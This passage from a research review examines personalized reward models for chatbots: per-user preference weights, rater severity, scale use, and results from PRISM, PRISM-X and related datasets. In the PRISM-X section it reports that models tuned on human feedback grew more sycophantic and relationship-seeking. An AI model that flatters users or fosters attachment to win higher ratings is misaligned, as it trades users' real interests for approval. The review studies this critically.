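user's reward = weight₁ × reward₁ + weight₂ × reward₂ + …

The rewards are the same for everyone, and the model learns them from all users' choices. Each user has their own set of weights, which can't be negative and must add up to 1. For a new user, the developer keeps the shared rewards fixed and estimates only the weights, which takes far fewer choices than training a separate reward model.

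Suppose there are two shared rewards, one for brevity and one for step-by-step structure. Ana's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and Ben's are 0.2 and 0.8.

| Response | Brevity | Structure | Ana's reward | Ben's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Step-by-step answer | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, Ana picks the short answer 80% of the time, and Ben picks the step-by-step answer 60% of the time. Real shared rewards have no labels and may not match any quality people could name.

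The individually tuned chatbot in PRISM-X similarly represents each user with an embedding that mixes shared components. Kirk and colleagues trained the chatbot on each choice twice, once with the user's own embedding and once with a generic one, so that it would also work for new users.

A list of weights doesn't show how certain the developer should be about them. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes each user with a bell curve. Its centre represents the user's taste, and its width represents the uncertainty, which generally shrinks as the user makes more choices.

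### Rating habits in the weights

A rater's severity doesn't affect weights learned from choices between two responses, because it applies equally to both. Halo effects and a habit of choosing short answers do affect those choices, so the model will learn them as preferences.

Low choice consistency can also look like a weak preference. Suppose one shared reward favours long answers and another favours short ones equally strongly. A user who strongly prefers long answers and chooses carefully gets weights of 1 and 0. A user with the same preference who often clicks carelessly might get 0.6 and 0.4. That leaves a net preference of 0.2, the same as for a careful user who only slightly prefers long answers.

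If there is a single shared reward and its weight can take any value, the weight is just a slope, like that of the line Raj fits for each user.

### Do personal weights predict new choices?

LoRe's published results suggested that personal weights help a great deal. On PRISM, Bose and colleagues reported a pair accuracy of 71.0% with only about four training examples per user, compared with 62.5% for a pooled model.

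A formatting error affected these figures. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that the published code stored chosen responses as ordinary text and rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the rejected response by its punctuation. In their runs, fixing the error lowered LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, roughly the level of the reward model it started from. Lee and colleagues also tested LoRe on PRISM, with a smaller language model, and got 60.0% accuracy, compared with 60.1% for a pooled model.

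Lee and colleagues' own method reached 61.8% accuracy. The method also changes how the model trains, so it is unclear how much of this 1.7-point gain comes from personalization. When they kept the personal weights but used the standard training penalty, accuracy fell to 58.2%, below the pooled model's.

Gains from personalization are larger when researchers build strong tastes into the data. For simulated users whose choices mostly follow one of ten existing reward models, Lee and colleagues' method reached 95.3%, compared with 90.4% for a pooled model. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of good answers written to differ mainly in whether they meet one user's requirements. It has only one question per user, so it can't test whether preferences last.

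Eldagla and colleagues tested the contribution of personal taste more directly by splitting each user's weights into two parts:

user's weights = average weights + user's deviation

In the example above, the average weights are 0.5 and 0.5, and Ben's deviation is −0.3 and +0.3. Without his deviation, the short answer would get a reward of 1.0 and the step-by-step answer 0.5, so the model would wrongly predict that he would choose the short one. If deviations capture real tastes, removing them should make predictions of new choices worse.

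Among 200 people from Community Alignment, a dataset of choices from five countries, removing each person's deviation from the average weights changed pair accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. These people had a median of 225 pairs each. The average weights alone were about 3 points more accurate than the original reward model. Personal deviations didn't improve accuracy even for people with more than 200 pairs, so a shortage of data can't easily explain the result. For new users, estimating a deviation from five pairs lowered accuracy by about 1.2 points, although this estimate was uncertain.

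On PRISM, too, a model fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than a model fitted to somebody else.

The researchers then checked whether their method could find personal tastes. They altered the numerical representations of PRISM responses so that two groups of users had exactly opposite preferences. With about 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can detect a strong, simple taste in a dataset as small as PRISM, but it could still miss tastes that are weaker or depend on the subject. For example, a user might want numbered steps for recipes but a single paragraph for medical questions.

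### Stable differences in PRISM

Chen and colleagues looked for stable preferences in simpler features of the text. They measured 12 features of 29,347 opening responses, including length, lists and headings, and relevance to the prompt, then estimated how much each one affected people's scores. They compared only scores that the same person gave to answers to the same prompt, so each person's general tendency to score high or low cancelled out.

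Length had the largest average effect. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, after adjusting for the other features and the language model that wrote it. Relevance to the prompt added 3.7 points, and refusals or disclaimers such as "as an AI" took away 2.1.

Chen and colleagues then estimated how much each of these weights varied between people and between one person's conversations. To correct for differences in scale use, they divided each person's scores by the typical spread of that person's scores. On this corrected scale, the weight on length averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If people's weights follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them lie between 0.06 and 0.40, and roughly 9% of people prefer shorter answers. There were also smaller lasting differences between people in the weights on refusals, coherence, density of information,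 and lists and headings.

Correcting for scale use removed almost all the apparent variation in people's weights on relevance. The standard deviation was 1.9 in raw points and 0.002 on the corrected scale. People who seemed to care more about relevance had probably just spread their scores more widely. Differences in length weights remained after the correction, so they look more like taste. Careless rating can't easily explain them either, because it should also reduce a person's weight on relevance.

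The length weight varied as much between one person's conversations as it did between people. On average, people rewarded length more when they had written a long prompt or were discussing a controversial topic. But the lasting differences between people barely changed when Chen and colleagues adjusted for these patterns, so they don't come only from some people habitually writing long prompts.

### Why one person's taste is hard to measure

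Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from two random halves of their conversations. Stable preferences should produce similar weights in both halves, but the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02.

A simulation explains how this can happen even if lasting differences are real. The researchers generated artificial scores for the same conversations and responses, with lasting differences of a known size:

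| Lasting differences in the simulation | Correlation between halves for length |
|---|---|
| None | 0.001 |
| As large as the estimates from the real data | 0.044 |
| Twice as large | 0.133 |

We should expect a correlation near zero from such short histories because each half contains a lot of error. Error here includes both noise and changes in taste from one conversation to the next. As with the reliability of offsets, the correlation is the lasting share of the variance, so a value of 0.044 means that the error variance is about 22 times the lasting variance. Half of a typical person's history contains only about three conversations and 11 scored answers, and those answers also differ in many ways other than length.

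It is easier to detect that people differ than to estimate one person's preference. If some people reward length more than others, the effect of length on scores should be slightly more similar across one person's conversations than chance would produce. This similarity is too weak to be useful for Ben alone, but it can become clear across 1,396 people.

The evidence for lasting differences still depends on one statistical model, which found a much stronger signal for length in the real data than in any of the 100 simulations without lasting differences. The observed correlation for length, 0.018, fits both the simulation with lasting differences and the one without them, because chance alone moves a correlation by about 0.03 with this many people. A second method with weaker assumptions was also too imprecise to confirm lasting differences in length weights.

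At that ratio, error would shrink to the size of the lasting differences after roughly 60 conversations, if each included about four scored answers, as in PRISM. Someone who chats once a day would have 60 conversations in two months, but users of an ordinary chatbot rarely score four answers to the same prompt.

People's stated reasons for their choices were much more reproducible, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76 between halves. Part of this comes from some people's habit of rating every reason highly. When Chen and colleagues looked only at which reasons a person rated higher than their others, the correlations fell to between 0.29 and 0.54.

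### Small gains in prediction

Chen and colleagues also tested whether personal information helps predict which of two answers a person will score higher. Their simple pooled model predicted 65.8% of pairs correctly. The table shows how much each change to this model raised or lowered its accuracy.

| Change to the pooled model | Change in pair accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Add requests from the person's other conversations | +0.13 |
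| Add the person's liking for particular language models | +0.13 |
| Add personal weights on features | −0.02 |
| Add importance ratings from the survey | −0.23 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Use a more flexible pooled model with no personal information | +1.11 |

A gain of 0.13 percentage points is about one extra correct prediction per 770 pairs. Requests were the only personal addition with a gain clearly above zero, but the researchers tried a dozen sources and did not correct for the number of tests. The more flexible pooled model learned directly from pairs and could represent combinations of features, such as length mattering more for some prompts than others.

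Personal weights slightly improved predictions of the scores themselves, lowering the average squared error by 2.1. If the typical error were 23 points, as in Raj's analysis, this would reduce it by about 0.05 points.

Scale use can explain why scores became more predictable while rankings did not. Suppose the pooled model predicts that Ben will score one answer 20 points above another, but he uses a narrow part of the scale and the real gap is 5 points. Shrinking all his weights to a quarter of their size corrects the gap without changing which answer comes first. To change the order, the model has to fit different priorities for Ben, which requires accurate estimates of his weights relative to one another. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it follows from the same mathematics as Raj's finding that positive slopes can't change pair accuracy.

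### What people say they want

Users' direct requests can reveal a preference that is hard to estimate from their scores. Chen and colleagues searched PRISM participants' written comments for requests such as "too long" or "more detail". They found at least one request for shorter answers from 7% of participants and at least one for longer answers from 24%.

People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations rewarded length less when they rated later ones. This is good evidence that the length weight reflects something people want, because the requests came before the scores and didn't use the rating scale. The search for these requests missed around four-fifths of those a human reader would find, so a better search might predict the length weight more accurately.

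Before the conversations, participants had rated the importance of seven general attributes, such as factuality and creativity. Their relative priorities didn't predict how much they rewarded length, but did predict which language models they liked. Someone who gave creativity a high priority tended to score a model higher if other participants had found it creative. This effect disappeared when the researchers matched each priority with the wrong attribute, so it wasn't just a liking for models that are good all round.

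### Two years later

PRISM-X tested whether tuning a chatbot on individual feedback still helps after two years. The 530 returning participants, from 52 countries, wrote a prompt and chose between answers from four models without knowing which was which. Later they talked to all four, scored them, and said how much they would pay per week for each.

| Model | First choice | Score compared with base model | Price compared with base model |
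|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on PRISM, with the participant's embedding | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Tuned on pooled PRISM feedback | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Base model | 22.0% | – | – |
| Given a written description of the participant | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

The individually tuned model led the base model by 9.8 points in first choices, and tuning on everyone's feedback accounts for 6.5 of those points. The remaining 3.3 points were of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.045, or 0.054 after correction for multiple tests).

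Even this small gap may not come entirely from personal preferences, because the individually tuned model also had a different design and training procedure from the pooled one. A cleaner test would have included a model that used another participant's embedding, but none of the four did. If Ben liked answers generated with Ana's embedding as much as those generated with his own, the advantage would have to come from the design or training.

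The comparison could also understate how much people differ. Kirk and colleagues point out that a pooled model can learn which kinds of answers suit which kinds of prompts. If Ben mostly asks for practical instructions, and most people who ask for them like numbered steps, the pooled model's answers may suit him even though it has no information about who he is.

Participants' stated wishes seemed stable. When Kirk and colleagues showed them what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. When offered the chance to edit the text, 47% did, mostly making small changes. But people may find it easy to agree with their own earlier words, especially if these were as general as "be accurate and respectful". The 92% agreement doesn't show that the same people would still choose the same answers.

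### Is a taste for length or flattery a preference?

In PRISM-X, the two models tuned on human feedback also wrote longer first answers than the base model, averaging 355 characters compared with 306. Each additional 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant would choose an answer. If length itself caused this, the extra 49 characters would multiply the odds by about 1.25. The odds were actually 1.31 times the base model's for the pooled model and 1.46 times for the individually tuned one, so length could explain most of the first advantage and over half of the second.

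The tuned models also became more flattering. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. Sycophancy meant excessive agreement and flattery, and relationship-seeking meant acting like a friend instead of a tool. The last column is the product of the other two and roughly estimates how much each trait added to participants' scores.

| Trait | Increase with tuning | Score points per unit of the trait | Contribution to the score |
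|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, tailored content | 0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

These associations are adjusted for length, but they don't prove that flattery caused the higher scores. A developer still has to decide whether to give people more of what they rate highly.

Such tastes arguably count as preferences because, unlike severity, they change which answer a user chooses, so they fit the definition of the preference signal used so far. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that most disagreements between annotators in the datasets they examined came from factors such as unclear tasks and response style, contrary to the usual assumption that disagreement is just noise. A developer who removes differences in taste as errors would replace users' tastes with the developer's own.

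The argument for treating preferences for long or flattering answers as bias is that people may reward a feature for something it only appears to provide. Long answers seemed more factual to PRISM participants, but a user who chooses them for that reason gains no facts when a chatbot pads its answers. People can also enjoy flattery now and be worse off later. Kirk and colleagues cite research suggesting that sycophancy makes people behave less considerately toward others and that relationship-seeking chatbots can create emotional attachment, but PRISM-X measured only immediate reactions.

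The case that ratings reflect personal preference is stronger for length. People differ in how much they reward longer answers, and their ratings match the length they ask for. To check whether Ben wants the information or only the appearance of thoroughness, a developer could show him a detailed answer, a padded one and a short one. If he likes the padded answer as much as the detailed one, length is probably misleading him.

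There is much less evidence for a lasting personal taste for flattery. Chen and colleagues counted phrases of praise and validation in PRISM and found that these phrases had almost no effect on scores, and that the effect showed no lasting differences between people. Their word list could have missed subtler flattery, and PRISM's answers were short. But if most people reward flattery to a similar degree, a pooled model will learn to reward it too, and modeling individual rating habits won't correct this. The developer would have to reduce flattery for everyone, or measure how people feel about the advice after acting on it.

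Developers can't use a rater model to decide whether Ben's immediate choice or his later judgment should count, but they can tell him that he tends to choose longer or more flattering answers and ask whether he wants them. Participants in PRISM-X generally welcomed this kind of control. On average, they rated the acceptability of personalization based on explicit ratings and stated wishes at 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or psychological traits.

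## Does ignoring rating habits give some users worse-aligned models?

Most of the accuracy figures so far are averages over all users, which can hide large differences between them. A model that predicts 68% of pairs correctly may do so for every user, or it may be right 80% of the time for 70% of users and 40% of the time for the other 30%. To find out which users get worse-aligned models when a developer ignores rating habits, we need to measure how well a model suits each person.

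### Measuring alignment for one user

A user's average satisfaction score can't be that measure, because it partly reflects how severely the user rates. Even if a chatbot served Ana and Ben equally well, Ben's lower scores would make him look worse served. The company would then find a link between severity and poor alignment where none exists.

Choices avoid this problem because a person's severity affects both answers equally. The developer can hold back some of Ben's choices during training and count how many the reward model predicts correctly, which gives the model's pair accuracy for Ben. Alternatively, the developer can show Ben answers from two chatbots, without naming the chatbots, and count how often he picks each.

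The blind comparison is more direct because it tests the chatbot itself, while held-out choices usually test only the reward model. Results from the two tests can differ a lot. Raj cites research on a personalization benchmark where the rank correlation between reward models' pair accuracy and the accuracy of the resulting chatbots was only 0.08–0.31. Ma and colleagues report a closer match on their benchmark of personal requirements. The best reward model they tested picked the right answer in 72–76% of pairs, depending on the subject.

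The highest possible pair accuracy also differs between users. Suppose Ana picks the answer she prefers 95% of the time and Ben does so 80% of the time. A model that always predicted the answer each user prefers would score 95% for Ana and 80% for Ben. A model that scores 76% for both has learned almost everything it can about Ben's preferences but has missed much more about Ana's.

A developer can estimate the ceiling by showing users some pairs twice. If Ben picks his preferred answer with probability p, independently each time, he repeats his choice with probability p² + (1 − p)². For p = 0.8, this is 68%. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) similarly define the room for personalization as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the consistency of users' own preferences. They think this consistency is unlikely to exceed 0.9 for people.

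Held-out choices also can't reveal a bias they share with the training data, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out. If Ben made all his choices after night shifts, a model that learned what he likes when he is tired would pass the test. Replacing Ben with a language-model judge doesn't solve this, because the judge's biases would then affect the results.

*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) uses blind votes to rank models separately for each of 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. It then compares each user's ranking with the one based on everybody's votes. The average correlation was 0.04 when the rankings were computed with the Bradley-Terry model and 0.43 when they were computed with Elo, the rating system from chess. Since both methods used the same kind of votes, the large gap suggests that many individual rankings are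 unstable. A model that wins its only two comparisons with a user can end up at the top of that user's Bradley-Terry ranking by luck. The low correlations therefore overstate how much users' tastes differ.

### Thumbs as a filter for training data

A developer can improve a chatbot by keeping the answers that received a thumbs-up and training the chatbot to imitate them. Suppose two groups of users each receive 100 answers of the same quality. The lenient group gives 80 thumbs up and the severe group gives 50. The developer keeps 130 answers, 62% of them from the lenient group.

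The most predictable effect is on subjects and languages. If the lenient group writes in Portuguese and the severe group in German, the chatbot trains on 60% more examples in Portuguese than in German. Even if 55% of users belong to the severe group, the lenient users supply 57% of the examples, assuming everyone has equally many chats.

The effect on style is harder to predict. Suppose half of each group's answers are short and half are step-by-step. The lenient group prefers short answers, and the severe group prefers step-by-step answers. The two preferences are about equally strong on the log-odds scale.

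| Group | Short answers with a thumbs-up | Step-by-step answers with a thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient, prefers short | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Severe, prefers step-by-step | 17 of 50 | 33 of 50 |
| Examples kept | 62 | 68 |

The lenient group supplies most of the examples, but step-by-step examples are slightly more common overall. Lenient users approve of nearly everything, so their approvals only slightly favour the style they like. The severe group's approval rate is close to 50%, where a difference in preference changes the number of approvals the most. A group that approved of only 5% of answers would have little influence on either subjects or style.

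Severity can distort what a model learns about style more seriously if the groups have been receiving different kinds of answers. Suppose the lenient group got 80 warm answers and 20 neutral ones, the severe group got 20 warm and 80 neutral, and warmth made no difference to anyone's ratings. Warm answers would receive 74 thumbs up out of 100, and neutral ones only 56. A pooled model would wrongly learn that people prefer warmth, and would start giving the severe group more warm answers even though that group has no preference for them.

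Companies train on this kind of signal. Han and colleagues trained Meta's chatbot on "Love" reactions and say the method also suits other signals, such as thumbs ratings or whether a user comes back the next day. They recommend signals that are plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction. A signal can meet all three criteria even if some users give it much more readily than others.

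Rating habits can't disadvantage users in this way when users choose between answers, or when the developer converts each user's scores for the same prompt into pairs. They can if the developer keeps every answer scored above a fixed cut-off, such as 70. With thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the developer can compare answers rated by the same user, or weight the examples so that each group counts equally. People who give more feedback will still have more influence, which is a separate problem.

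### Users who spread their scores widely

Suppose a developer trains a pooled model to predict scores instead. Ana prefers short answers, scoring them 90 and step-by-step answers 10. Ben prefers step-by-step answers but uses a narrow part of the scale, scoring them 55 and short answers 45.

A model that minimizes squared error predicts the average score for each kind of answer, which is 67.5 for short and 32.5 for step-by-step, so both users get short answers. With eight users like Ben for each user like Ana, the two averages would be equal, and with nine the model would give everyone step-by-step answers.

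In general, the gap that the pooled model learns between two answers is:

pooled gap = average over users of (slope × difference in quality for that user)

The slope acts as a weight. Subtracting each user's offset doesn't change this, because the offset already cancels in the gap. Dividing each user's scores by their typical spread does change it, as in the scale correction Chen and colleagues applied to PRISM. But Ana may really care eight times as much as Ben about the difference, and dividing by the spread would then remove information the developer wanted.

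With choices, Ana and Ben get one vote each, however widely they spread their scores, but a pooled model still follows consistent users more closely than inconsistent ones. With thumbs, everyone has only two rating levels, but very lenient and very severe users have less influence. In the Rasch formula, a user with a threshold of 0.5 approves of a response of quality 1 about 62% of the time and a response of quality 0 about 38% of the time. A very lenient user with a threshold of −3 approves of them about 98% and 95% of the time. The lenient user's taste therefore contributes about an eighth as much to the difference in approval between the two responses.

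### Lenient users who get poor answers

Rating habits can also mislead a company when it decides which users to help. Suppose the average score over all users is 70, and the company reviews the chats of anyone who averages below 60.

| User | Rating habit | Quality of answers compared with average | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 15 points lenient | 15 points worse | 70 |
| Ben | 15 points severe | Average | 55 |

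The company investigates Ben's chats, although the answers he gets are as good as most people's, and overlooks Ana. If whole groups differ in how leniently they rate, a company that compares average scores by country or age will make the same mistake on a larger scale.

A user's severity doesn't affect choices here either, but a choice between two poor answers doesn't show that both are poor. The company could occasionally ask each user to choose blind between an answer from its own chatbot and one from a reference chatbot. If most users pick the reference answer half the time and Ana picks it 70% of the time, she is poorly served compared with what is available. The company could also track changes in each user's scores, since a stable offset cancels out. This would show whether Ana's answers had got worse, but not whether they had been poor from the start.

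| Route | Thumbs | Scores | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient users supply more training examples | Affected | Affected if the developer uses a fixed cut-off | Immune |
| Users who spread their scores count more | Users who approve of almost everything or nothing count less | Affected | Immune, but consistent users count more |
| Dashboards miss lenient users who get poor answers | Affected | Affected | Immune to severity, but can't show absolute satisfaction |

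### When the correction does harm

The simplest correction for severity is centring, or subtracting each user's average score from that user's scores. Suppose people who write in Swahili get worse answers and so give an average score of 60, while everyone else gives an average of 70. After centring, every user's average is 0 and the difference between languages disappears. A reward model trained on centred scores can still learn which of two Swahili answers is better, but the company can no longer tell from those scores that Swahili answers are generally poor.

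Equal quotas for training data have a similar weakness. Suppose the company keeps the best half of each user's answers, so that lenient and severe users supply the same number of examples. If only 20 of Ben's 100 answers were any good, 30 of the 50 it keeps are bad, and the chatbot learns to imitate them. A filter based on thumbs would have excluded most of those bad answers because Ben disapproved of them.

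Removing unreliable raters can also change whose views count. In PluriHarms, inconsistent annotators gave lower harm ratings, so the filter that Ghafouri and colleagues tested would mostly drop people who see less harm.

Shrinkage pulls each user's estimate toward the average, so it produces the largest errors for unusual users. The next table shows the expected squared error for users at different distances from the average offset. It uses the variances from the earlier shrinkage example and assumes six ratings per user, which puts the estimate halfway between the user's own value and the average.

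| True distance from the average offset | Everyone gets the average | User's own average | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 100 | 25 |
| 10 points | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 30 points | 900 | 100 | 250 |

If Ben rates 30 points more severely than average, shrinkage typically estimates the difference at 15 points, and the company will mistake the other 15 for dissatisfaction. He would be better off without shrinkage, as would anyone more than about 17 points from the average. But he is still much better off with shrinkage than if the company treated him as an average rater. Typical users are worse off with shrinkage than if the company treated everyone as average, because that assumption was already right for them and estimating their offset adds some noise.

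Raj reports that PEBS helped 71.9% of PRISM users and hurt 28.1%, and presents this as the usual trade-off of shrinkage. These figures probably compare PEBS with a single line for everyone, because Raj separately reports that PEBS did better than unshrunk personal lines for 77.3% of users. If so, the 28.1% are probably mostly people with ordinary rating habits, and some who were unlucky in which of their scores Raj held out. Users with unusual habits are more likely to be among the 22.7% for whom PEBS did no better than an unshrunk line. Raj doesn't break either group down by severity.

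"Hurt" here means that PEBS predicted a person's scores less accurately. It does not mean the person would get worse answers, since the correction does not change the order of the answers.

The estimate of a user's severity also depends on how many ratings they gave. PRISM users in Raj's analysis gave between 6 and 144 scores. With Raj's variances, a user who is 30 points more severe than average is estimated to be about 17 points more severe after 6 scores and about 29 points after 144. Raj points out that users with few ratings may come disproportionately from underrepresented groups, and recommends a separate audit of minority raters when decisions depend on unusual users.

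Shrinkage has more serious consequences when a developer applies it to tastes. If the model pulls Ben's weight on step-by-step structure toward the average, he may keep getting short answers until he has given a lot of feedback, while a user with average tastes gets suitable answers from the first day.

### Does severity follow group lines?

If severity differs by gender, age or culture, ignoring it could disadvantage a whole group rather than just scattered individuals.

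Safety ratings show how far individuals can differ. In DICES, a public dataset, 123 people balanced by gender and ethnicity judged the same 350 conversations between people and a chatbot. *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments* (Niu, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) fitted the many-facet Rasch model to a random sample of five raters and 100 conversations. The raters answered "no", "unsure" or "yes" to six questions about each conversation, such as whether it contained bias or misinformation.

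Severity ranged from −0.83 to 1.66 logits, a difference of 2.49, so at each step of the scale the most lenient rater's odds of choosing the higher answer were about 12 times the most severe rater's. If the most severe rater had a 20% chance of choosing the higher of two neighbouring answers, the most lenient would have a 75% chance. All five people rated the same conversations, so differences in the material can't explain this gap.

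In this analysis, a "severe" rater is one who rarely answers "yes", because "yes" reports a problem and gets the highest number. The most severe rater reported almost no harm, and so was the most lenient toward the chatbot. A company that combines safety ratings with satisfaction scores has to reverse one of the scales first, or it will correct some users in the wrong direction.

The raters applied their own standards consistently, which suggests carelessness wasn't the main cause of the differences. But the six questions didn't measure one common quality, so a single severity value may combine several views of harm. Niu and colleagues argue that such differences may be legitimate and that a developer shouldn't automatically remove them in training. Their analysis has only five raters and doesn't compare groups, so it can't show whether severity differs between groups.

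PRISM has enough people to compare groups of users. Gender explained 1.8% of the variance in users' offsets and was the only characteristic that Raj found to be related to them. If there were equal numbers of men and women, this would correspond to a gap of about 3 points out of 100, while people typically differed from their own gender's average by about 11 points. The gap may not reflect a difference in severity, because participants wrote their own prompts and received different answers. A small group could also differ from the rest without explaining much of the total variance.

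*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of different prompts by drawing everyone's prompts and answers from one pool. The 1,095 participants, recruited in the United States and Germany, each rated five answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, and about three people rated each one.

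| Group | Compared with | Difference in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | 18% less toxic, 21% less stereotypically biased |
| Conservatives | Liberals | About 27% more emotionally aware, 28% more sensitive |
| Black participants | White participants | 44% more emotionally aware, 58% more sensitive |
| People aged 51–60 | People aged 18–30 | 41% less helpful |

The percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe differences in odds rather than points on the rating scale. If 50% of White participants gave at least a certain rating for emotional awareness, 44% higher odds would mean that 59% of Black participants did.

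These differences don't look like general severity, which should affect ratings of all five qualities. Men found the answers less toxic but not more helpful, and conservatives found them more emotionally aware but not less toxic. The groups may have different standards for particular qualities or understand the words differently, which would be a failure of measurement invariance. One severity value per person can't correct either problem.

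### Models tuned on different groups

Ali and colleagues also tested whether such differences carry over into models. They tuned seven language models separately on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, using the same number of ratings from both groups in each pair. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' answers.

Models tuned on women's ratings were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those tuned on men's. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives', and models tuned on White participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those tuned on Black participants'. In each case, the model with the better score was tuned on ratings from the group that had judged the original answers more critically. Differences in how critically people rate may therefore carry over into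 the models tuned on their ratings.

But the experiment doesn't show that any group got a worse model. Nobody asked conservatives whether they preferred the model tuned on conservatives' ratings. GPT-4o-mini agreed with expert reviewers 85% of the time, but its judgments of emotional awareness may be closer to those of liberal or White participants. If so, the models tuned on the other groups' ratings would get lower scores even if those groups liked them better. Blind comparisons of both models by members of both groups would show which model each group prefers.

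Another of their experiments suggests that discarding disagreement makes training less effective at reducing toxicity. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for the majority vote and 0.039 when the researchers kept only answers on which all raters agreed. Keeping every rating also leaves more training examples, which might explain part of its advantage over the majority vote. But averaging each answer's ratings leaves no more examples than the majority vote does, and it still reduced toxicity by 0.229, so the information in the disagreement seems to have helped.

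### Who gets the worst predictions?

Several recent studies report accuracy for individual users or for the worst-served group. They define that group by how rare its tastes are, not by how its members use a rating scale.

*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses two datasets with constructed users. In Personal-LLM, the minority is the 15% of users whose preferences have the least support among other users. In DSP, each user has one of five types of preference, and three of these types have only 5% of users each. The table shows pair accuracy for users with rare and common preferences.

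| Method | Personal-LLM (rare / common) | DSP (rare / common) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 57% / 88% | 31% / 79% |
| GPO, a personalized model | 34% / 89% | 34% / 78% |
| P-RLHF, a personalized model | 70% / 89% | 70% / 78% |
| P-RLHF with extra weight on rare tastes | 73% / 90% | 73% / 76% |
| P-RLHF trained further on rare tastes only | 87% / 74% | 83% / 49% |
| PAFO | 75% / 91% | 74% / 79% |

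An accuracy of 31% is worse than guessing, so the pooled model would usually give these users the answer they like less. Personalization doesn't guarantee an improvement, since GPO did much worse than the pooled model for the minority in Personal-LLM.

Giving rare tastes more weight in training helps the minority, but in DSP it lowered accuracy for everyone else by two points. PAFO is designed to avoid this trade-off. It first trains a specialist model for each group, then trains a single new model to reproduce the reward gap that the group's specialist gives for each of that group's pairs. The developer needs to know the groups only during training. But identifying real users with rare tastes would be difficult, because short histories measure individual preferences poorly.

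Severity can't have caused the gaps in these results, because the models learned from choices. A developer who switched from scores to choices would remove severity but could still serve users with rare tastes poorly. Kang gives a theoretical reason for this in models that combine shared rewards with personal weights. These models learn efficiently only if users' weights together cover every direction of taste that can change which answer is best. If hardly anyone cares about a certain quality, the data contain little information about it, and the few people who do care will get poor predictions.

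Dong and colleagues count someone as a minority user if the majority vote matches that person's choices less than half the time. For one of their eight simulated Personal-LLM users, it matched only 33% of the time. The pooled model failed to capture this user's preferences, a shared personalized model captured them only partly, and a separate model for each user preserved them.

By contrast, nearly all the methods performed about equally well on their one dataset of human choices, in which five annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts. The majority vote matched each annotator's choices 81–87% of the time, so there was no minority user to protect. These annotators may have less varied tastes than chatbot users, but the result suggests that real gaps may be smaller than the simulated ones.

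Training a reward model to better predict a user's preferences can also make it less accurate on other tasks. When Dong and colleagues trained a reward model further on individual preferences, its accuracy on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20% on the two simulated datasets. A user with unusual tastes might then get answers that are in the right style but less safe or less well reasoned.

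*One Adapts to Any* (2026) proposes giving more weight to users whose choices are hard for the model to learn. This may help people with unusual tastes, but careless users' choices are hard to learn too. If Ben clicks at random a third of the time, the model's error on his choices will stay high whatever it learns about him, and the extra weight will mostly add noise. A developer could reduce this risk by comparing the model's accuracy for each user with the highest accuracy possible, estimated from how consistently that user repeats the same choices.

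### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained models with and without a correction for rating habits and compared the results for severe and lenient users. The claim that ignoring these habits gives some users worse-aligned models is therefore untested.

Raj's experiment with relabelled pairs comes closest to answering this question, but Raj reports only gains averaged over users. These gains might have gone mainly to severe users, mainly to lenient ones, or equally to both.

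To test this directly, a developer could collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a few thousand users and measure each user's severity on anchor responses. The developer would train one chatbot on the raw ratings and another on ratings weighted so that severe and lenient users count equally. All users would then compare the two chatbots blind, on their own prompts. If ignoring severity harms severe users, they should prefer the corrected chatbot more often than lenient users do.

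The effect could be small. If severe users preferred the corrected chatbot 53% of the time, the developer would need about 2,200 independent choices from them to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. To have the same chance of detecting a 3-point difference between severe and lenient users, the developer would need about twice as many choices from each group.

The developer should also train two chatbots on choices, one with the same weighting and one without. In this comparison, the weighting should not help severe users more than others. If severe users still gained just as much from it, the cause would have to be something else they have in common, such as the subjects they ask about or their tastes.
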